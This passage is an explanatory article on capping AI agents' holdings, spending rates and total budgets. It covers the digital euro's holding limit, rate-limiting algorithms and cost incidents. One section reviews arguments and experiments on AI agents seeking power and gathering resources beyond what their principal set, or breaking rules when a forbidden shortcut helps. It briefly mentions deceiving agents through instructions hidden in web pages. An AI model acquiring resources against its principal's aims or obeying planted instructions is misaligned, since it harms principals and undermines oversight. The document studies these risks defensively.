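# Holding limits, spending-rate limits and cumulative budgets for AI agents

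## What an agent can accumulate, and what the three limits measure

Holding limits, spending-rate limits and cumulative budgets are three ways to restrict how much money, computing power or other countable resources an artificial intelligence (AI) agent can gather and use. A holding limit caps how much the agent can have at any one time. A spending-rate limit caps how much it can spend in a set period, and the allowance renews when the period ends. A cumulative budget caps how much it can spend over its whole task or lifetime, and does not renew automatically. All three kinds of limit were in use before AI agents existed. A shop keeps only so much cash in the till, a bank card has a daily withdrawal limit, and a research grant eventually runs out. AI agents are a new kind of spender because they can make thousands of payments in an hour while the person paying for them is asleep.

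Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Many current agents are what he and others call language agents. A person supplies an objective in ordinary language, a large language model (a program trained to produce text) develops a plan, and surrounding software carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that sets its limits.

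The model can reach the bank account only through the surrounding software, so that software, the bank or the cloud provider has to enforce the limit. Writing the limit into the model's instructions is a poor substitute. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models often exceeded a budget stated in the prompt when the budget was tight.

### What there is to accumulate

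A resource here is anything countable that an agent can hold or use up. Ye and Tan list the usual ones for language agents: model tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for), calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, seconds of computing time and dollars.

These resources differ in what happens when nobody uses them. Money and prepaid credit are storable, so a dollar unspent today is still there tomorrow. Processors and user accounts are reusable, since work doesn't consume them and the agent has them until it gives them back. Processor-hours and calls allowed per minute expire if unused. An agent can't save processor-hours for later, but it can stockpile storable claims on future hours, such as reservations or prepaid computing credit.

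For reusable resources, a limit on how much an agent can hold also limits how fast it can use them. An agent that may hold ten processors can use at most 240 processor-hours a day. This isn't true of money, because an agent whose wallet may never hold more than $500 can spend that amount many times a day if something keeps refilling the wallet. Google Cloud has separate quotas for how much of a resource a customer has and how fast the customer consumes it.

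### The accounting identity

For any single resource, the agent's holdings follow from what came in and what went out:

H(t) = H(0) + R(t) − S(t)

H(t) is what the agent holds at time t, H(0) is what it started with, R(t) is everything it has received up to t, and S(t) is everything that has left it up to t. An agent that starts with $100, receives $400 and spends $350 holds $150. Receipts include top-ups (transfers that refill the agent's holdings), earnings, loans and refunds. Refunds are counted as receipts instead of being subtracted from spending, so S never falls. R never falls either, but H can rise or fall.

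A small balance is therefore compatible with any amount of spending. An agent that received $1,000,000 and spent $999,990 has a balance of $10, and so does an agent that received $10 and spent nothing. The identity also applies only to what the account records. If an agent pays $300 for computing credit, its dollar balance drops by $300, though it may be just as well equipped as before.

### The limits as constraints

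Each of the three limits caps a different quantity in the identity. The table also includes the per-transaction cap, which limits the size of a single payment or request, because settings menus often list all four together.

| Limit | Condition | When room comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Holding limit, K | H(t) ≤ K at every time t | When the agent spends or gives something back |
| Spending-rate limit, P per period w | S(t + w) − S(t) ≤ P for every t | As earlier spending drops out of the period |
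| Cumulative budget, B | S(t) ≤ B at every time t | Never, unless the principal raises B |
| Per-transaction cap, M | Each payment ≤ M | Immediately, with the next payment |

Enforcing the holding limit requires only the current balance. The spending-rate limit requires a record of recent payments, and the cumulative budget requires a running total of all payments since the start. Ye and Tan use a cumulative constraint, under which the consumption of each resource so far must stay within its budget. They point out that the share of the budget used can only grow.

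The per-transaction cap needs no record of past payments, so it cannot limit their total. A cap of $50 blocks one payment of $5,000 but allows a hundred payments of $50. It is still a decent guard against a misplaced decimal point.

The spending-rate condition applies to every stretch of length w, whenever it starts. Many real limits are looser. They may apply only to calendar days, each starting at midnight, or use a token bucket, in which an allowance builds up at a steady rate to a fixed maximum and each expense reduces it.

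A "monthly budget" of $3,000 that resets on the first of each month is a spending-rate limit, despite its name. It allows up to $36,000 over a year, with no cap on the total if the agent keeps running. A cumulative budget of $3,000 allows only $3,000 in total. The two are equivalent only if the agent stops running before the first reset. If the agent can spend again after the period ends without anyone renewing the budget, the system has a spending-rate limit.

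The running example from here on is an agent whose wallet may hold up to $500 and is automatically topped up to that amount every midnight. The agent may spend up to $200 per calendar day and $3,000 in total on a 30-day task. In the notation above, K is $500, P is $200 with w equal to one calendar day, and B is $3,000.

### Why principals limit agents

The most common worry is a runaway bill. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which an engineering team deployed a research system made of four specialised agents. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification in a loop that ran for eleven days, until an invoice arrived for $47,000, or about $4,270 a day. The team had set no stop conditions or budget, and nobody was monitoring the cost. All eight agent frameworks in Ye and Tan's comparison offer caps on the number of rounds and on running time, which can stop a loop like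 this one, but somebody has to switch them on.

Another reason to limit an agent's funds is that outsiders may steal them. A thief can copy the agent's payment key and spend as if he were the agent, or he can deceive the agent with, say, a false invoice or instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads. By the accounting identity, the loss in either case cannot exceed what the wallet held at the start plus whatever flowed in before someone cut off access, and the principal controls both amounts in advance.

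The remaining reason is that an agent, or a group of agents working together, might acquire resources to pursue goals that its principal never set. This reason is more speculative, and philosophers have written far more about it.

### The argument that resources help with almost any goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to acquire resources. The transcript of the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot built to play chess. Almost any goal, even one that sounds as harmless as playing chess, is easier to reach with more space, time, energy and matter, and a system that cares only about chess has no particular reason to avoid hurting others to get them. *Rational agents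 have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's site, applies the argument to computing power, which the robot needs to run its algorithms, and money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors. The robot would also rather have both soon, because early resources serve for longer and give it a lead over rivals. If that is right, the speed of acquisition matters as well as the amount.

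In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. They work with finite Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a fixed number of states by choosing actions, and a reward function attaches a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward, counting later rewards at a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there on, taken over many possible reward functions:

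POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − r(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can reach from s, and r(s) is the reward of s, which is subtracted because the agent gets it whatever it does. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one with the higher reward has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

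The proof considers a wide branch of the environment that contains a copy of everything a narrow branch offers, and more. Whenever a reward function makes the narrow branch the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the wide branch better. The rearrangements of rewards that favour the narrow branch therefore never outnumber those that favour the wide one. Shutdown is about as narrow as a branch can be, so for most reward functions optimal policies avoid it where they can.

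The theorem does not show that agents will accumulate money or processors. The worked example includes neither, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also concede that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removes the need for optimality and extends the result to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. It does not establish which utilities training will produce.

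The most recent assessment, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), focuses on that gap. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that something would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he observes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also objects that avoiding shutdown is different from gathering resources, and that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument to get from one to the other. Their theorem, he adds, can favour harmless behaviour too. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.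 Finally, he argues that counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged is little guide to the values it has. A man who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if his preferences were rearranged in a certain way, but that does not make it a matter of luck that he helps her.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against the catastrophic version of the argument, but the case for limiting an agent's wallet to $500 does not depend on that version. He grants that most people sometimes pursue money. However, his point about rearranged values also applies to the modest version, because it leaves open how often a trained agent would gather more than its task needs.

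Tarsney is more sympathetic, and his results lend some support to the claim that acquiring money, energy and computing power is useful in general. He treats these as all-purpose resources that make an agent more effective at whatever ends it has. He calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than his other results because this is an idealisation, and no real resource helps with every end. He also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. He expects the argument to predict best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and to predict rather little for agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and expensive. An agent with $200 a day belongs to the second group. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards certain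 choices, such as those that leave less to chance, but Tarsney reads him as not counting power-seeking among the convergent goals.

Experiments are a better guide to present systems. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave language agents realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help. Violations were rare overall and concentrated in particular conditions. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or indispensable, increased violations more than raising the task's stakes did, and the experiments found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. If this carries over to money, a budget too small for the task is a hazard because it can make the forbidden shortcut the only way to finish. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found no clear case of full intentional power-seeking, and suggests that the systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough.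 The absence of cases can't confirm that explanation, though it may be right, and a review of earlier systems is weak evidence about later ones.

So the third reason for limits rests on a plausible tendency of unknown strength. That is enough to justify a cap that barely hinders the agent's work, but it is weak support for a severely restrictive one.

### Six forms of accumulation

An agent stuck in a loop, a thief and a scheming agent can all produce the same entries in an account, so it makes sense to test the limits against patterns of accumulation rather than motives. Six patterns cover most cases.

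- Stockpiling: the agent receives more than it spends, and H climbs.
- Spending in a burst: a large share of the money goes out within minutes, perhaps on a thousand rented processors, before anyone can react.
- Slow steady spending: each day's outlay looks ordinary, and S climbs for months.
- Conversion into uncounted assets: the agent turns a limited resource into something the limit does not count, such as gift cards or prepaid computing credit. The balance falls and the agent's means do not.
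- Spreading over several agents or accounts: ten wallets with $500 each hold $5,000, and every one of them respects a $500 limit. Delegation, in which one agent hands a task and part of its allowance to another, can create such wallets in the normal course of work.
- Earning or borrowing: the agent sells something or takes out a loan, and R rises with money the principal never sent. A loan also creates a commitment, a future expense that the agent has already bound itself or its principal to pay, and S shows nothing of it until the payment goes out.

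## Holding limits: caps on what an agent has at one time

Stockpiling is the pattern a holding limit addresses most directly. Spending only lowers a balance, so a wallet with a $500 limit can exceed it only when money comes in or when something already in the wallet rises in price. The wallet's operator therefore has to compare each incoming payment with the remaining room, and needs a rule for payments that would exceed the limit.

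Suppose the agent in the worked example holds $450 and a customer pays it $200 for a report. The wallet provider can refuse the payment, queue it until the agent has spent enough to make room, or accept it and move the $150 above the $500 cap into an account the principal owns.

Refusal is the simplest rule, and it does no harm when the payment is a top-up, since the principal keeps the money. It works badly for earnings and refunds. The customer still owes $200, and a merchant who owes the agent a refund may have no other way to return it. A queue solves that problem but weakens the limit, because an agent with $500 in its wallet and $2,000 in the queue can plan on $2,500, even if it has to spend the money in portions. With sweeping, the customer has paid, the agent has $500 and the principal has the rest. The swept money needs to go to an account the agent cannot draw from.

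### The digital euro

The most fully developed holding limit is for people who would use the digital euro. The European Central Bank (ECB) is preparing this electronic form of cash, which euro area residents would keep in wallets run by banks and other payment companies. If people moved their savings into it, banks would lose deposits that support their lending, so the draft law caps what each person may hold. The ECB's *Progress on the preparation phase of a digital euro* states that the aim is to moderate saving in digital euros without ruling it out.

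The cap applies to a person, who may have wallets with several providers, so no provider can check it alone. *The digital euro* (2026), from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes a single access point, a central interface that stores a pseudonymous ID for each user and the information needed to apply the limit. Providers can check the limit there, and the central banks still can't identify the user.

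The designers chose to sweep any excess into a linked bank account. If the limit were €3,000, someone with €2,900 in the wallet who received €400 would keep €100 of it there, and the other €300 would go to the bank account. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, explained in a speech covered by Ledger Insights that rejecting the payment wouldn't be very user-friendly. Central bankers call this mechanism the waterfall. If the wallet holds too little for a purchase, the missing amount comes out of the bank account, which the ECB calls the "reverse waterfall". Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, uses "reverse waterfall" for the overflow from the wallet to the bank account.

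Some users would not have the waterfall. Users must expressly authorise the transfers, according to Vixio's *Digital Euro Legislative Push Gains Pace, Despite Holding Limit Debate*. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, would also let providers decide whether to link wallets to accounts at other institutions. Without a linked account to take the excess, a payment that would exceed the limit presumably fails.

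A holding limit should count reserved money as well as the available balance. The ECB's design lets a payer reserve money for a later payment, such as a hotel bill. The reserved amount comes off the available balance but stays in the payer's account until the payment goes through or the reservation lapses. If an agent's wallet worked this way and its limit counted only the available balance, the agent in the worked example could reserve $500, receive another $500 at midnight, cancel the reservation and hold $1,000.

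The digital euro would also work offline, with the money stored on a phone or card. Offline wallets would have their own holding limit and a cap on each transaction, to contain money laundering and security risks. The Council wants the offline limit to cover at least 72 hours of everyday spending. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back digital euro plan with strict privacy and cash safeguards* reports that anyone who lost the device would lose the money on it without a refund. The offline limit therefore also caps how much a person could lose with one device.

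For businesses, the European Parliament's economic committee proposed a limit on time instead of amount. A business could hold digital euros only to collect incoming payments, and for no more than 24 hours. A shop could take in €40,000 on a Saturday as long as it moved the money out by Sunday. An agent that sells things could follow the same rule, though a thief who broke in just before the daily transfer would get the whole day's takings.

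Nobody has yet set the digital euro limit for individuals. Ledger Insights traces an early figure of €3,000–€4,000 per person to an ECB analysis of capping all digital euros at €1–1.5 trillion. The ECB later tested limits from €500 to €3,000 at the request of EU lawmakers, and stresses that the range is not its own position. It found no significant threat to financial stability, even in an extreme flight from bank deposits. At a €3,000 limit, up to €699 billion, or 8.2% of retail sight deposits, could leave the banks, according to ECB simulations cited in The Business Times' *Digital euro clears key hurdle as EU seeks to break free*. A limit per person also bounds the total because the number of people is roughly fixed, but a limit per agent does not if someone can always create another agent.

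The law is unfinished too. The Council wants to set the limit jointly with the ECB. The Parliament's committee would leave it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, on the ECB's recommendation and with a review at least every two years. The full Parliament voted 416 to 169 to open negotiations, as The Brussels Times' *Digital euro gains momentum as MEPs approve privacy-focused currency talks* reports. The latest round, on 18 and 19 November 2026, ended without agreement, and ABC Color's *El BCE comenzará la prueba piloto del euro digital* (2026) lists the maximum holding among the open points. Nobody has yet run the digital euro at scale. The ECB plans a pilot with central bank staff from the second half of 2027 and a launch in 2029, and the Bundesbank expects the level of the limit to be decided only shortly before launch.

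### What the cap blocks

Suppose the principal in the worked example sent the agent $500 every midnight instead of topping its wallet up to $500. If the agent spent $200 a day, it would have $9,000 at the end of the 30 days, compared with $300 under the holding limit.

The limit also stops any single payment larger than the balance. The agent cannot pay $5,000 upfront for a month of rented processors, even if it has a good reason to. It may still get the processors if the supplier accepts instalments or bills later.

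A holding limit works best against theft. If a thief with the agent's payment key empties the wallet on Monday afternoon and again after each top-up, and nobody cuts off his access until Thursday evening, he gets $2,000. If the wallet had held $15,000 from the start, he would have taken all of it on Monday.

A holding limit still protects the principal's money when the software that checks payments fails. A daily spending cap depends on a check at the moment of payment, so an attacker who bypasses the check can exceed the cap. A low balance needs no such check, because the attacker can't take money that the principal didn't send to the wallet. Fireblocks, which provides wallets for digital assets, advises customers in its documentation for AI agents to keep an agent's balance small, because that caps the worst-case loss even if an attacker takes over the agent or the computer it runs on.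 It also warns that the agent's transfers on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) are irreversible, so limiting losses in advance is more useful there than seeking a refund.

A holding limit protects funds only if the wallet has no overdraft or credit line and the attacker cannot order top-ups or reach the account that receives the sweeps. An agent that pays with an ordinary credit card has no such protection, because the card lets it spend money it does not hold.

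In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde made an expensive mistake with a wallet that had no holding limit. Its creator, Nik Pash, describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a social media account and $50,000 in cryptocurrency. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply unprompted. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged from it online.

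Then a software error forced Pash to start a new session. The agent read its old conversations and resumed the habit, but didn't learn that it already owned about 52 million tokens. A stranger asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency at the time) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole amount for what it had just bought, and sent it all. Pash put the loss at roughly $450,000.

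This explanation is Pash's own. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) cites observers who suspect a decimal or interface error instead. The blockchain records the transfer, and on either explanation, a gift meant to be about $300 became a gift of every token in the wallet. Pash had chosen to risk $50,000, but gifts from strangers had raised the amount at risk about tenfold. A $50,000 holding limit that counted gifts and swept out the excess would have kept the loss to $50,000 or less. The sweeping would have had to continue, because by Pash's account the wallet was back above $300,000 by the end of the day.

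### Holdings whose price moves

Lobstar Wilde's loss is hard to value. Pash puts it at about $450,000, Whale Alert at about $442,000 and ForkLog at about $250,000. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. A quoted price comes from recent trades, which may be small, and selling 5% of a token's entire supply is likely to push the price down.

A principal can set a holding limit on such assets in units or in dollars. A limit of five tokens is easy to enforce, but if the price rises from $100 to $1,000, the agent can hold $5,000 worth instead of $500. A limit of $500 needs a source of prices, and a price rise can put the agent over it even when there is no incoming payment to refuse. If the price doubles for an agent at its limit, the system has to detect the change and sweep out half the tokens, and the agent stays over its limit until that happens.

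When price sources disagree, using the highest price is the cautious choice, because it keeps the agent's holdings down. But an outsider could then block the next top-up by sending the agent a worthless token with an inflated price, which would use up the $500 limit. A simpler rule is to let the wallet keep one asset with a stable price and to sweep out everything else on arrival, whatever its quoted price. Fireblocks says that customers commonly fund agents with USDC, a token designed to stay at one dollar. The digital euro avoids the problem because the limit and the holdings are both in euros.

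### What passes through

Under the holding limit alone, the agent in the worked example can spend $15,000 in 30 days, five times its cumulative budget. It can spend the $500 it starts with and up to $500 more after each of the 29 midnights during its task. It can also spend $1,000 in a short burst, with $500 just before midnight and $500 just after.

How much money can pass through a capped wallet depends on its refill rule. The table applies different refill rules to the $500 wallet of the agent in the worked example, with no other limit in force.

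| When the wallet refills | Most the agent can spend in 30 days | Largest single payment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $500 | $500 |
| Every midnight, up to $500 | $15,000 | $500 |
| Whenever the balance runs low | Whatever the funding account can supply | $500 |
| At the moment of payment, by the missing amount | Whatever the funding account can supply | Whatever the funding account can supply |

The digital euro belongs in the last row. The ECB points out that people with a linked bank account could make large payments whatever their wallet's balance, because the wallet would refill automatically from the account. They could also receive payments above the limit, because the excess would be swept into the account. This suits the ECB, which wants to keep savings in banks and doesn't mind how much money passes through the wallet. A principal who copied the whole design for an AI agent would have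 a holding limit that restrained neither spending nor theft, so only the sweep is worth copying.

In August 2026, Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the Atlanta software company Maxio, checked his phone at dinner and saw that a weekend of coding with Anthropic's AI agent, Claude, had cost him $1,000, which he called "pretty annoying". His account was set to buy more prepaid credit automatically, $1,000 at a time, and it charged his card without asking him again. Many of his employees have spending limits and must ask for approval when they reach them, but he had exempted himself. Mint, drawing on Jenkins's interview with Fortune, quotes him as saying that the agent's own mistakes often use up the money. Mint mentions no cap on the number of refills, so continued use could have led to more charges.

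### Is a prepaid balance a spending limit?

Companies that sell payment tools for agents differ on holding limits. One of them, ATXP, describes a prepaid balance as a "structural spending ceiling" in *AI Agent Payment Horror Stories (And the Architecture That Prevents Them)*. When the balance reaches zero, all spending stops, even if the agent is mistaken or has been deceived. In one example, a developer who has a $29 subscription in mind tells an agent to buy the "best" plan. The agent picks one at $499 a month, but the charge fails because the balance is only $50. ATXP names no customers in its stories, so they show how the ceiling should work but are not evidence of how often it has worked.

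Fireblocks' documentation calls the wallet's balance "a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend". Its later warning that the balance check is "not a spending limit" refers to a narrower feature, which lets the agent's own software check before paying whether the wallet holds enough money. By default, the agent won't sign a payment that the wallet can't cover, but the customer can turn the check off. The check also doesn't prevent overpaying. An agent with $500 can still pay $480 for something worth $5, because a funded wallet pays whatever the merchant quotes unless a separate rule forbids it.

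The first remark holds only until the next top-up, and the same documentation recommends topping up on a schedule.

So whether a prepaid balance limits spending depends on who controls the top-ups. If each top-up requires a new decision by the principal, ATXP is right, and the balance works as a cumulative budget. If top-ups arrive on a fixed schedule, the balance limits how much the agent can spend between them, but the total can keep growing for as long as the schedule runs. If the agent's spending automatically triggers a top-up, the balance limits only the size of each payment, and if the top-up happens at the moment of payment, it doesn't limit even that.

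A principal can also lose control of top-ups without noticing. An agent that can read and answer his email may be able to approve its own request for more money, and a principal who taps "approve" forty times a day isn't considering each request. Only an account that the agent cannot access should be able to top up the agent's wallet, and the amount that account can send should be capped. Fireblocks advises combining scheduled top-ups with an hourly or daily spending cap enforced outside the agent's software, so that if one is set incorrectly, the other still applies.

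## Spending-rate limits: caps on how fast an agent spends

A spending-rate limit directly caps how fast an agent can spend, whereas under a holding limit with nightly top-ups, that speed depends on the refill schedule. The agent in the worked example may spend up to $200 per calendar day however much its wallet holds, so the software that approves its payments has to calculate how much of the allowance is left each time.

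Engineers usually cap an agent's spending rate with one of four algorithms, several of which come from computer networking, where they limit data or requests instead of dollars. All four can be described as a limit of "$200 a day", but they differ greatly in how much an agent, or a thief, can spend in ten minutes.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed window adds up the spending in each calendar period and starts again from zero in the next.

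```
if a new day has begun:  spent = 0
if spent + amount > 200:  refuse
otherwise:  pay, and add amount to spent
```

*APEX* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that buy access to online services. The system blocks a request before any money moves if the day's spending plus the new amount would exceed the daily budget. To apply this limit, the software has to store only a total and a date.

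Because the $200 daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $200 at 23:55 and another $200 at 00:05, and its $500 wallet is large enough to allow this. It then has to wait almost a full day to spend more, so the average is still $200 a day, but a thief could take $400 in those ten minutes.

Every fixed window allows a double burst like this, and longer windows allow larger ones. A limit of $6,000 per 30-day period averages $200 a day but lets an agent spend $12,000 around the reset. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps on what customers may spend on its models, starting at $500 on the lowest standard tier. Customers who reach their cap regain access at midnight UTC on the first of the next month, so one on that tier could spend $1,000 around the reset, though separate limits on requests and tokens per minute would slow the spending.

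A principal who has to use a fixed window can set the reset for a time when somebody is awake. In MetaMask's *Delegation scopes*, which documents spending permissions for a cryptocurrency wallet, the user chooses when the first period begins. A reset at noon still allows the same $400 of spending, but someone is more likely to notice.

A sliding window removes the fault by looking back 24 hours from each payment.

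```
recent = sum of all payments in the last 24 hours
if recent + amount > 200:  refuse
otherwise:  pay, and record the amount and the time
```

An agent that spends its full $200 allowance at 23:55 can't spend more until 23:55 the next day. This is the strict condition S(t + w) − S(t) ≤ P, and enforcing it requires a record of every recent payment. Keeping that record is easy for a wallet that makes a few hundred payments a day but burdensome for a company that checks billions of requests.

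Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries and protects web traffic, therefore uses an approximation. Desgats explains it in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*. The software keeps one total for the current period and one for the previous period, and assumes that the earlier requests arrived evenly. Suppose the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include three-quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests.

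That figure comes from web traffic, and an agent that times its payments could do more damage. If it spends $200 at 23:55, the estimate falls to $150 by 06:00, and the software approves another $50. By the next evening, the agent can have spent nearly $400 in 24 hours. It can't spend that much in ten minutes, because the estimate falls by only $8.33 an hour. Since an exact record of payments is easy to keep, wallet developers have little reason to use the approximation.

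### The token bucket

A token bucket holds an allowance that grows at a steady rate r up to a maximum b. Each payment reduces the allowance by its amount, and anything that would overflow the bucket is lost. (The "tokens" are units of allowance and have nothing to do with the tokens that language models read and write.) With b = $200 and r = $200 a day, the rule is:

```
allowance = min(200, allowance + 200 × days since last update)
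if amount > allowance:  refuse
otherwise:  pay, and subtract amount from allowance
```

Starting with a full bucket, the agent might go through these states:

| Time | Allowance before | Payment requested | Result | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 00:00 | $200 | $150 | Paid | $50 |
| Monday 06:00 | $100 | $120 | Refused | $100 |
| Monday 12:00 | $150 | $120 | Paid | $30 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | $200 | None | | $200 |

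The bucket would have held $230 by Tuesday noon, but its maximum is $200, so $30 of allowance lapsed. The agent also spent $270 in the first twelve hours of Monday, more than a limit of "$200 a day" seems to permit.

The most it can spend in any interval follows from a short calculation. Let A be the allowance at the start of an interval of length τ, and A′ the allowance at the end. In between, the bucket gains at most rτ, and less if it is full for part of the time. Whatever the agent spent must have come out of the starting allowance or the gain, so

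spending = A + gain − A′ ≤ b + rτ

because A is at most b and A′ is at least zero. An agent can reach this bound by emptying a full bucket at once and then spending the allowance as fast as it returns. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of an online networking textbook, proves the same result for data packets, starting from a full bucket.

For the agent in the example, the bound is about $201 in ten minutes, so the midnight fault is gone. But over 24 hours, the bound is $200 + $200 = $400. To guarantee that the agent spends no more than $200 in any 24 hours, the principal has to choose b and r so that the burst plus a day's refill equals $200. A $50 bucket that gains $150 a day does this, but the agent can then average at most $150 a day in the long run and can't make a single payment above $50.

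A spending-rate limit can use two buckets, with each payment needing enough allowance in both. The textbook pairs a small bucket that refills quickly, to control the peak rate, with a larger one that refills more slowly, to control the average. A principal could combine a $40 bucket that gains $40 an hour with a $100 bucket that gains $100 a day. The first keeps spending below $47 in any ten minutes, and the second limits it to $200 in any 24 hours.

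The textbook also lists three things a network can do with a packet that exceeds the allowance: delay it, drop it, or mark it and send it on. A payment system can likewise delay a payment, reject it, or let it through and flag it for someone to review. Delay disrupts the agent least, but by the time the payment goes out, the price may have changed or the agent may have bought the item elsewhere.

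### Allowances that carry over

The remaining algorithm is a continuously accruing allowance. It grows at a steady rate like the token bucket's, but unused allowance never lapses.

```
allowance = initial amount + 200 × days since start − total spent
if amount > allowance:  refuse
otherwise:  pay, and add amount to total spent
```

The accruing allowance differs from the token bucket mainly in having no cap on the unused amount, so an agent that does nothing for 20 days can then spend $4,000 at once. The table shows the most the agent could spend after those 20 idle days, and over a whole 30-day task, with no holding limit or cumulative budget in force. The bucket starts full, and the accruing allowance starts at zero.

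| Rule, at $200 a day | Ten minutes, after 20 idle days | 24 hours, after 20 idle days | 30-day task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | $400 | $400 | $6,000 |
| Sliding window | $200 | $200 | $6,000 |
| Token bucket, b = $200 | $201 | $400 | $6,200 |
| Accruing allowance | $4,001 | $4,200 | $6,000 |

MetaMask offers a periodic permission, whose allowance resets each period, and a streaming permission, whose allowance grows every second. The streaming permission has a setting for the most it can ever release, which works as a cumulative budget. But according to MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference*, the default for a stream of a blockchain's own currency is no limit. If a user grants $200 a day, leaves the maximum blank and forgets about the permission, a thief who gains control of it 100 days later can take $20,000 at once, provided the wallet holds that much.

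Carry-over is useful when an agent needs to save for a large purchase. With an allowance of $200 a day, it can save for three days and buy a $600 dataset, whereas a fixed or sliding window with the same daily limit blocks the purchase however little the agent has spent. Allowances that expire may also encourage waste, since an agent that expects to need something tomorrow has a reason to buy it tonight.

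A token bucket with a larger maximum is a reasonable compromise. With b = $600 and r = $200 a day, the agent can save up for the dataset, and a thief who arrives after a long quiet period gets $600 instead of thousands. The $500 wallet limits an accruing allowance in a similar way, because the agent can't spend $4,000 at once if it holds only $500.

### Requests, tokens or dollars

Services that sell computing often limit requests per minute, mainly to keep their servers from being overloaded. A request limit restricts spending only if requests have a known maximum price. A hundred requests a day cost $2 at two cents each and $500 at five dollars each. Adding a per-transaction cap of $2 limits the cost of those hundred requests to $200 a day.

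*API Cost Protection*, by a Zuplo writer who signs as nate, describes a request limit that failed to prevent a large bill. A company had an AI contract-review service that cost $1.58 per document, with no cap on how fast an agent could spend. One Friday evening in 2026, an agent hit a timeout and began to retry. It processed each of the thousand contracts in a batch over a thousand times, which cost $1.6 million over the weekend. The software in front of the service approved every request because each was valid and within the rate limit. The details are hard to check because Zuplo sells spending controls and the company is unnamed, but the arithmetic is sound. Under a limit of 100 requests a minute, an agent that makes 99 a minute makes 142,560 a day, which cost about $225,000 at $1.58 each.

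A user on Google's developer forum had a similar problem on a smaller scale. According to *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, someone used his key to make over a billion requests to Google's Gemini models in about a month. The rate limit refused 99% of them, but Google still billed him $6,909 for the rest.

Counting model tokens comes closer to counting money, but the price of a token varies too. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) notes that large providers charge three to eight times as much for tokens the model writes as for tokens it reads. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports that a request to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the usual rate for input and one and a half times the usual rate for output, and that DeepSeek's prices depend on when it processes the request. Anthropic doesn't count most models'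 cached input (text stored from an earlier request) towards its token limits. A customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can therefore process ten million if 80% come from the cache, but it still pays a reduced rate for the eight million cached tokens.

So a principal who wants to limit an agent's spending should measure it in money. But nobody knows the exact cost of a model's answer until the model finishes writing it. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* documents a dollar limit that estimates each request's cost from its tokens and the model's prices, and records that cost after the request ends. If an agent sends many requests at once, they can all pass the check before any of their costs are added to the total. This produces overshoot, which is spending beyond a limit before the limit takes effect.

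### A stolen key

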